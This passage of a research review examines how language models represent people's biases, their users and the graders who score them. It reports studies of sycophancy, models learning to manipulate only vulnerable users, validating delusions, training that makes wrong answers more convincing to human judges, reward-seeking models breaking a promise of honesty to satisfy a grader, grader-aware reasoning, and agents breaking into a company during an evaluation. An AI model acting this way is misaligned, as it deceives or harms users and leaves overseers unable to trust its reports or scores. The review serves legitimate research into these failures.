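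A model could predict the child's answers by following a description of her rule, much as GPT-5 followed the formulas for updating beliefs. It would have to avoid using its own knowledge of subtraction to correct her answers, which the newer models failed to do with people's guesses. It would also need to know her rule. A teacher who has seen only her answer to 47 − 25 can't tell her from a child who subtracts correctly, so the harder part may be working out the misconception from her answers.

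### Shared biases or knowledge about biases?

The clearest successes come from models using knowledge about biases. When Cheng and colleagues gave a model a formula, it was applying a theory it had been given. GPT-4.1 was also using knowledge about biases when it became extremely biased on request, since the only change was the instruction to show biases.

The best candidate for a bias that models share with people comes from Pilli and Nallur, who gave GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it the decisions alone, with no participant to imitate. They report that both models still gave biased answers. If so, a model could predict the bias in people by making the choice itself. But, as with their effect sizes, what they count as bias may only be a preference for one of the options. Garden-path sentences are another plausible case. A language model reads a sentence in order and predicts what comes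 next, so a misleading beginning might mislead it as it misleads people. To test this, Aher and colleagues would have had to ask the model for its own judgement of each sentence as well as Ms. Olson's.

Centaur is harder to classify. It can predict biased choices without being told which bias to show, just as a simulator that had the bias itself could. But all its extra training was in predicting participants' choices, so it may have no choices of its own to compare with its predictions. Its knowledge of how people choose and its tendency to choose as they do could be the same thing.

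Most of the biases in these experiments were famous, so the models could have learned about them from text. A better test would be the one Stich and Nichols suggested for people, which was to find a quirk that most people have but few know about. Researchers could look for a bias that psychologists discovered after a model's training data ended, and see whether the model predicts it without being given a description. If the model predicted the bias and also showed it in its own choices, simulation would be a good explanation.

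## How do language models model their users, including mistaken ones?

Most of the people in those experiments were strangers whom a prompt described in a few sentences. A user writes half of the conversation, which gives the model much more information. *Language Models Model Us*, a forum post from a research programme in the winter of 2023–4, reports that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic details about essay writers from their text alone.

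Researchers call a language model's internal picture of the person it is talking to its *user model*. Users may not notice that a model is forming one. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, apparently because it has assumed the user is French.

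### Reading and changing a user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. They couldn't find conversations labelled with the user's traits, so they had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then trained probes to identify each trait from the chat model's internal activity.

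To test whether the model used this information, the researchers pushed its activity towards one kind of user or another while it answered questions such as how to style hair for a formal event, with 30 questions for each trait. GPT-4 then judged which of the two answers to each question was meant for, say, a woman and which for a man. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Trait | Best probe accuracy, simulated users | Answers matched to the right kind of user |
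|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% |

Some of the changes affected factual claims as well as style. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, its answer was that there were no direct flights. A poorer traveller may prefer a cheaper route, but her income doesn't affect which flights exist.

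Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed the model's estimates during a conversation and let users change them. Nineteen people tried it. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college-educated" would have scored higher, at 82% or more, because all 19 people had at least a college degree, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women.

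Even when a probe's estimate of a user was wrong, it could accurately reflect how the model was treating them. One man who hadn't mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model represented him as a woman. The researchers saw several cases like this.

### What the model assumes and what it will say

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce therefore measured *revealed beliefs*, their term for what a model's answers imply about the user. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, that answer implies that the user lives in Japan.

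Researchers trained a second copy of the model, the decoder, to take in the first copy's internal activity and answer questions about it in words, such as which nationality the model attributes to the user. They tested the decoder on real conversations with users who had stated their gender in a survey. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder named the user's true gender in 61% of cases, while asking the model directly gave the right answer in 56%. The decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief more often, in 73% of cases.

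With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder was right about gender in only 47% of cases. Asking the model directly was much less accurate, at 26% with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues think that gender is a sensitive subject for a model to guess about openly, and that direct questions may become less reliable as models improve.

A revealed belief may also be created by the question used to reveal it. When asked to write a story about the user, the Llama models nearly always made the main character a woman, whatever the conversation had been about. The researchers kept only conversations in which requests for a biography and an obituary gave the same gender. Even so, the model may have had no estimate of the user's gender until it was asked to write about the user.

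The steering experiments are better evidence that some estimates exist beforehand. Choi and colleagues altered the model's activity until the decoder output a different trait, then checked whether the model's answers also changed. The answers usually changed when the decoder read every layer. A decoder that read one middle layer was about as accurate, but steering with it had much less effect on the model.

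### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

A user's false belief is harder for a model to represent than the user's age or gender, because the model has to keep the belief separate from its own representation of what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can do this, and a later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covered 24 models. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

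Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the results. The table shows how much less often models acknowledged a false belief than a true one.

| Models | "I believe that …" | "Mary believes that …" |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost no trouble with Mary's beliefs, as we would expect from their scores on false-belief stories. They must be able to represent a belief they take to be false, so something about being addressed by the believer interferes.

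The models seem to be answering a different question, namely whether X is true. A likelier explanation than Gordon's ascent routine is that post-training teaches assistants to correct the person they are talking to, and they aren't talking to Mary. A model that ran the ascent routine from its own point of view instead of the user's would also answer this way, but it should make the same mistake about Mary.

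Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, found good evidence for something like this. They ran the first-person task on ten open-weight models, some from 2026, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. Accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones with "believe", and 50 points lower with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher for false claims. That makes sense if the models were judging whether the user's attitude was correct, because it is correct to doubt something false.

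The models' written reasoning also supports this. In a sample of chains of thought, about 43% mainly checked the facts. On false claims, these reached the right answer 25% of the time, and the rest did so 76% of the time. Accuracy on false claims with "believe" and three similar verbs was 48% without added instructions. It rose to 81% when Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check the facts, and fell to 37% when they told the models that they must.

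The right answer in this task is always yes, so an instruction that made models say yes more readily would also raise their scores. It would help to include questions such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X is false?" The task is also odd, because someone who announces a belief and then asks whether they hold it probably wants to know if they are right, and a person might well answer that question instead. Results could be quite different for I-statements in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for confirmation. Nguyen and Salim also did not test closed frontier models.

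### Agreeing with a mistaken user

*Sycophancy* is close to the opposite failure, in which the model gives up or withholds a correct answer because the user seems to believe something else. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. The paper also found a likely cause in human preference data, where a reply that matched the user's views was more likely to be preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. As *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* showed, even a modest preference of this kind can make agreement much more common after training.

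That can't be the whole explanation if models are sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences, and studies of base models have disagreed about whether they are. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace part of the disagreement to how researchers measure it. Most count how often a model changes its answer, which depends both on how strongly the user's claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They separate the two:

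gap = ln p(model's own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggested answer 10%, a gap of about 2.1 in log probability. Another model gives them 98% and 1%, a gap of about 4.6. If the user's claim shifts both models by 3 toward the suggested answer, only the first switches. Post-training tends to widen this gap, so a released model can look less sycophantic than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

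Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 versions of open models from five families. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answer, while every post-trained model dropped it more often than its base model did. If the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as doubtful ones.

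The result for base models may depend on how the conversation is set up, since these models weren't trained to hold conversations. Yao and colleagues cite another study in which small base models abandoned about half of their answers when challenged with no supporting argument.

### Mindreading, confusion or habit?

A sycophantic model might represent the user's belief as false but agree anyway. It might instead treat the user's belief as evidence about the facts, or it might have learned to agree without representing the user's belief at all.

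Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for the second explanation. They gave two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that one of the wrong answers was right. A claim from a credible source, such as an expert, changed the models' answers far more often than the same claim from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that switched tended to follow the source. But the user had slightly more influence than a neutral third party.

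If the models were only pretending to agree with the user to win approval, they should stop when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models in some cases that the user would read the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. In both cases, they also told the models that only factual correctness would affect their score. The user's false claim had about the same effect whoever would read the answer. This is evidence against the models deliberately seeking approval, but a model that has learned to agree may still do so out of habit when the user can't see the answer.

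Shapira and colleagues then studied two small open models. Using only examples of sycophancy, they found 1,000 connections, among billions, that seemed to support it, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, and their other abilities hardly changed. But they also became less likely to accept claims from experts, reference works and tools, even when the claim would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from such sources, about a third of the connections were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. So the two behaviours share some connections, but others may be specific to users.

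The same trade-off appears in the newest models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus also adopted only 27% of the suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct, so a lower adoption rate is not necessarily better.

Language models seem to defer to claims in the prompt because they treat those claims as evidence, and this deference is present before post-training. When a model backs down after a user challenges its answer, a learned habit of complying is a more plausible explanation. A bare "Are you sure?" contains very little evidence, and a model that was weighing evidence should give up its doubtful answers first.

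Neither behaviour requires a detailed model of the user, because the user has already said what she thinks. Agreement would be better evidence of mindreading if the language model had to infer the user's belief. Researchers could test this by altering the model's internal estimate of the user's opinion, as Chen and colleagues did with age and status, without changing the text. Excessive praise for a user's work may depend on such inference. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that this praise shares a mechanism with agreement about facts, so "sycophancy" may refer to several different things.

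### Users who are easily influenced

A network benefits more from modelling its users when different users reward different behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

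Training would favour manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that manipulation earns one extra point with them and loses one with anybody else. A model that manipulated everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation, while one that manipulated only the vulnerable users would gain 0.02. That gain is tiny, but the reward doesn't penalise this behaviour as long as the model can tell the users apart. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would see good behaviour in nearly all of them.

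The experiment shows that a model can learn to tell users apart, but not that it understands why some of them are vulnerable. The model could be responding to a turn of phrase that the vulnerable users share. Because the users were simulated, the experiment also doesn't show how clearly real people's messages would reveal that they are vulnerable.

### Users with delusions

Delusions are beliefs that don't change even with conflicting evidence. A clinician often has to acknowledge such a belief without endorsing it, so both failures described above would do harm. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) points out that validating a delusion goes against the training materials of professionals who work with psychosis. It adds that models are poor at metaphor and subtext, so they may not recognise a delusion that a user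 describes indirectly.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes conversations between language models and simulated users. In one, a lonely user asks to call the model Bradley, after someone special, and the model replies that it would be honoured to be "your Bradley". In another, a user who is losing touch with reality says that they need a "much higher perspective". The model calls this a natural step and later lists the tallest buildings in London, apparently without considering that the user might be in danger. In both cases, the model recognised what the user wanted to hear but failed to infer what was wrong. Models generally did worse when the harm was only implied.

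Evidence from real users is scarcer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who say that chatbots harmed them psychologically. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Because the sample includes only people who reported harm, many of them from a support group, these figures can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are. They also don't show whether the chatbots caused the delusions or went along with ones that were already developing.

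An experiment could separate these by giving different models the same user. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) does this with scripted users whose delusions develop gradually and come to include the AI itself, which tests whether a model recognises its own part in them. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), GPT-5 plays the user, drawing on a real person's earlier posts and samples of their style. In one condition, the prompt gives the chatbot a score for how delusional the user's latest post is. Comparing replies with and without the score could help show whether a model fails to recognise a delusion or recognises it and goes along with it.

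### What simulated users leave out

A fixed script gives every chatbot the same user messages, but the user in it can't react. If a chatbot gently questions a delusion, the user's next line is the same as if it had agreed, so the script can't show whether the gentle reply would have helped. A language model playing the user can react, but perhaps not as a real person would. Simulated people have tended to be too agreeable and too well informed, and a simulated user with a delusion might accept a correction that a real one would reject, which would make the chatbot look more helpful than it is.

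Simulated users can also make a model seem better at inferring users' traits than it is. When Chen and colleagues had models play men and women, GPT-4 correctly identified the assigned gender in 93% of the conversations. Choi and colleagues' decoder was 61% accurate on real conversations. The models and methods differed, but models asked to play a woman or a man probably write more stereotypically than most people do, and a probe trained on such conversations learns the stereotype.

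Researchers could check this against the real chat logs by giving a model one of the 19 users' conversations up to some point, having it write the user's next message, and comparing that with what the person wrote. The comparison would be most useful just after the chatbot had expressed doubt, because a simulated user seems most likely to give in then.

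## How do language models model the people and systems that judge them?

Unlike users, the raters and programs that score a model's answers in training usually don't write anything in the conversation, so the model learns about them mainly through the scores. A model that could predict those scores would do well in training, even when the scores were wrong.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how a model could learn to predict a judge's answers instead of answering honestly. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, using plans too complicated for people to follow. One part, the predictor, predicts what each plan will do and what the vault's camera will show. Developers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. To train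 the reporter, people watch recordings and write down their own answers.

This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* reports, in human terms, what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the recording and reports that.

Suppose people label 1,000 recordings by answering "Is the diamond there?":

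| What happened | Recordings | Camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed | 900 | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | 90 | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a picture of it in front of the camera | 10 | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The direct translator matches 990 of the people's answers and the human simulator matches all 1,000. The simulator's slight advantage in training comes entirely from the ten cases where the translator is right and the people are wrong. If the developers removed those ten recordings, the two reporters would get the same score, and the developers might not find out which one they had until the diamond was gone and the reporter said it was safe.

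The human simulator has to reproduce the judge's mistakes because it predicts the judge's answer. In the last row, the judge is wrong because they lack information, so the simulator only has to leave out what the camera doesn't show, much as SimToM removes from a story the events a character didn't see. If the judge also reasoned badly, for example by trusting any recording with a time stamp, the simulator would have to reproduce that too. Under the shared-bias condition, it would need either to have the same bias or to have information about it.

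A "human simulator" could predict the judge's answer from a theory of how people interpret recordings, without simulating anyone in the strict sense. A reporter could also give every answer in the last column by following the rule "say yes if the picture shows a diamond", which doesn't require representing a person at all.

### Attempts to rule it out

Better labels might not solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then write the labels. A reporter that predicted the watcher's answers would be wrong whenever a trick worked. But a reporter could match the operator's labels by predicting what a watcher would conclude after checking for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understood. AI assistants could teach people more physics,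 but the vault's AI might still have information that they lacked.

One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* starts from a thief who hides the theft of a diamond by putting up a screen that shows a film of it. Suppose the thief takes one second to do this, then half a second, then a quarter, until the camera no longer catches the screen going up. A human simulator would report the theft until then, and suddenly report that the diamond was safe. A direct translator would give much the same answer throughout, because what happened had hardly changed. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal activity changes only slightly.

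The Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its information as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would change abruptly too. The Center had a counterexample for each of the other main families of proposals.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it would fail, because they want methods that will still work for systems much more capable than people. So their counterexamples don't show that training is likely to produce a human simulator.

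They also claim that if the human labellers make any mistakes, training will select the human simulator. A reply in the forum discussion *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* disputes this kind of reasoning, arguing that rewards strengthen the particular processing that produced an answer, so a flaw in the scoring doesn't automatically select a model that exploits it. In our example, a network that began by translating honestly would be rewarded 99% of the time, and might never develop a simulator to gain the last 1%. That seems a fair objection to the claim that any mistake is enough, but it is weaker if mistakes are common or if the simulator is easier to learn than honest translation.

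### Habits and representations

Suppose a judge gives long answers higher scores than they deserve. A model could acquire a habit of writing long answers, or it could represent the judge's preference and write long answers to satisfy it. The two models would behave the same way until they learned, from something other than their scores, that the next judge preferred short answers. Only the model that relied on its representation of the judge would then start writing shorter answers.

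Real judges have many biases that could shape a language model's habits. A reward model has to infer what raters value from their flawed choices, and it may add errors of its own. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. *One Bias After Another* tested five strong reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as biases towards the styles of particular models.

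Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, reward models built on Llama favour what psychologists call "agency" (roughly, achieving things), while those built on Gemma favour "communion" (roughly, getting on with others), even after identical training on the same human preferences. A language model that perfectly predicted the human raters would therefore still mispredict some of the reward model's scores.

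### Biases a model has only read about

In 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic trained a model on documents describing invented biases of reward models. The model then satisfied some biases that had appeared only in those documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

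They first trained the model on documents describing 52 such biases, supposedly discovered by researchers at Oxford. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and lower scores to health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. In a second stage, they trained the model on pairs of replies to favour the one that satisfied more of the biases. They left five biases out of this stage and tested each of them on 100 requests where it clearly applied.

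The second stage made the model satisfy the five held-out biases more often, although the researchers had tried to remove every example involving them. So the model must have used what it had read, at least to know what those biases were, rather than only learning each behaviour separately from its rewards.

The result depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate high-scoring replies, it satisfied the held-out biases less often than it had after reading the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some replies that failed to satisfy a held-out bias where it applied, which would have taught the model not to satisfy it either. Training on pairs may have avoided this because usually neither reply in a pair satisfied the held-out biases, so the difference between the replies taught the model nothing about those biases.

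The researchers also found an internal feature that was active both when the model satisfied several biases, such as recommending films and adding unnecessary decimal places, and on the documents about those biases. This suggests the model had connected the behaviours with what it had read. But the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects in the original Llama, and the replication doesn't report an intervention on it.

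The model might have learned to do whatever the Oxford documents described, without expecting a reward model to read its answer. Or reading about a behaviour might make a model more likely to show it. Anthropic researchers have studied this separately, using documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of a request.

To test these explanations further, the researchers put news articles in the prompt. One article attributed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, either to a reward model or to somebody else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. A model that represented reward models as its judges should follow their preferences more than a mathematician's. In the original experiment, which used a Claude Haiku model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In Llama it grew only slightly, and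 the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. The evidence that the models learned to please reward models in general is therefore modest for Haiku and weak for Llama.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether training could make wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a small Llama model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a small programming model wrote code.

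The training rewards came from substitutes for human judges. For the stories, the substitutes were two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

People then judged answers from before and after training to 250 questions per task, without knowing which answers were which. The 35 people who judged the stories had three minutes per answer, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes. They earned more for judging correctly.

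| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

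Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly improved. The judges spent at least as long on the later answers, so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the story task. The reward models had no access to the story, so they could score an argument only on how good it sounded. The language model received so little of the story that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

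They then repeated one of the two story experiments with the full stories and a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it stayed close to chance when they gave the newer model the shortened stories. They also found that around a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

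The original story results still show what can happen when a reward can't distinguish right from wrong answers and the model can't find the right one. The model can then improve its score only by learning to argue well. These results provide little evidence about training in which both the model and its judge have the information they need. The programming result is less affected, but it comes from one small model and ten judges.

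Habits formed by the reward could explain all of this without the model representing a judge. The programming model's wrong programs often passed the tests people wrote, and Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict those tests. But most people wrote simple tests, which a program can pass by handling simple cases, whoever wrote them.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On their own model, the probe did little better than guessing. This could mean that the model had no internal state corresponding to an intention to mislead, though the probe may have just missed it.

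### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Experiments that change what a model believes about its judges give stronger evidence that models represent them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with models from OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A *grader* here is whatever scores the model's output, usually a program. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

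Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers double quotation marks in code, and starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users want double quotes too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and in the other their preferences are reversed. They then compared how often the two copies used double quotes:

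gap = rate when the grader prefers them and users don't − rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy from them.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, they could correctly tell from the gaps which party each model had learned to please.

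The researchers also applied the method to a moral choice. A model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. According to one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed this. The researchers tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

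| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column shows the difference after converting each rate p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which makes differences near 0% or 100% easier to compare with differences near 50%. By this measure, the late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

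The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading either set of documents, so the main effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. After learning this, the model nearly always kept its promise, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred it to complete the task.

Training that rewards cheating can increase this sensitivity. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86.

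The late version of o3 behaved very differently after reading the two sets of documents, which a habit of completing tasks can't explain. Its choices depended on a belief about the grader, and this is much better evidence of an internal representation than either of the earlier experiments. But the researchers couldn't rule out that something else in the documents made one party more persuasive. The size of the effect also varied between tasks, and the versions of o3 they tested aren't the ones the public used.

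The experiment also does not show that the model simulated the grader. The documents described the grader's preferences, so the model only had to remember and apply them, as someone with a theory of the grader would. Predicting how a hurried person would misread an argument would require more than knowing one of their preferences.

### Reasoning about graders and tests

Models sometimes write about their graders in their chains of thought. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asks for an odd number, but the prompt also describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A late version of o3 identifies the conflict and chooses to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, but they found reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of the transcripts from tests designed to detect reward-seeking.

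Schoen and Nitishinskaya's report for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the situation described in the prompt. They report that metagaming increased during part of o3's capabilities training, in games and tests of ability as well as tests of alignment.

The forum post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether some of the transcripts show metagaming. It discusses one from a test of what models know about their own situation, where thinking about developers and oversight may be part of answering the questions. But a reply in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* says that when fixing ordinary bugs, the model often thinks just as much about what the grader might check. The reply leaves open whether the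 model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Suspecting a test is also different from predicting how somebody will score it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that the model often correctly recognised a test of its alignment and still chose the misaligned action. Over capabilities training, it came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions. A model trying to look well behaved would have chosen the aligned action, so this model's beliefs about reward seem to have mattered more than its recognition of the test.

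OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

A model's written reasoning can leave out some of its thinking about its judges. Højmark and colleagues describe findings from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents that accompany its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

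Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 represented training tasks differently depending on how easy it was to get a high score by cheating. This distinction grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Weakening the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

This is good evidence that the model used a representation of the grader. But the intervention could also have lowered the reward by damaging the model generally, and comparing it with interventions of the same size on unrelated representations would help rule this out.

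The system card for Claude Mythos describes a case that comes closer to mindreading, in which a model considered whether its result would look suspicious to anyone who checked. The model had to predict what a person would infer from the result, as well as what a program would reward. But it could have learned what tends to arouse suspicion from the many stories, news reports and court records about people with the same worry, without imagining itself as the person checking.
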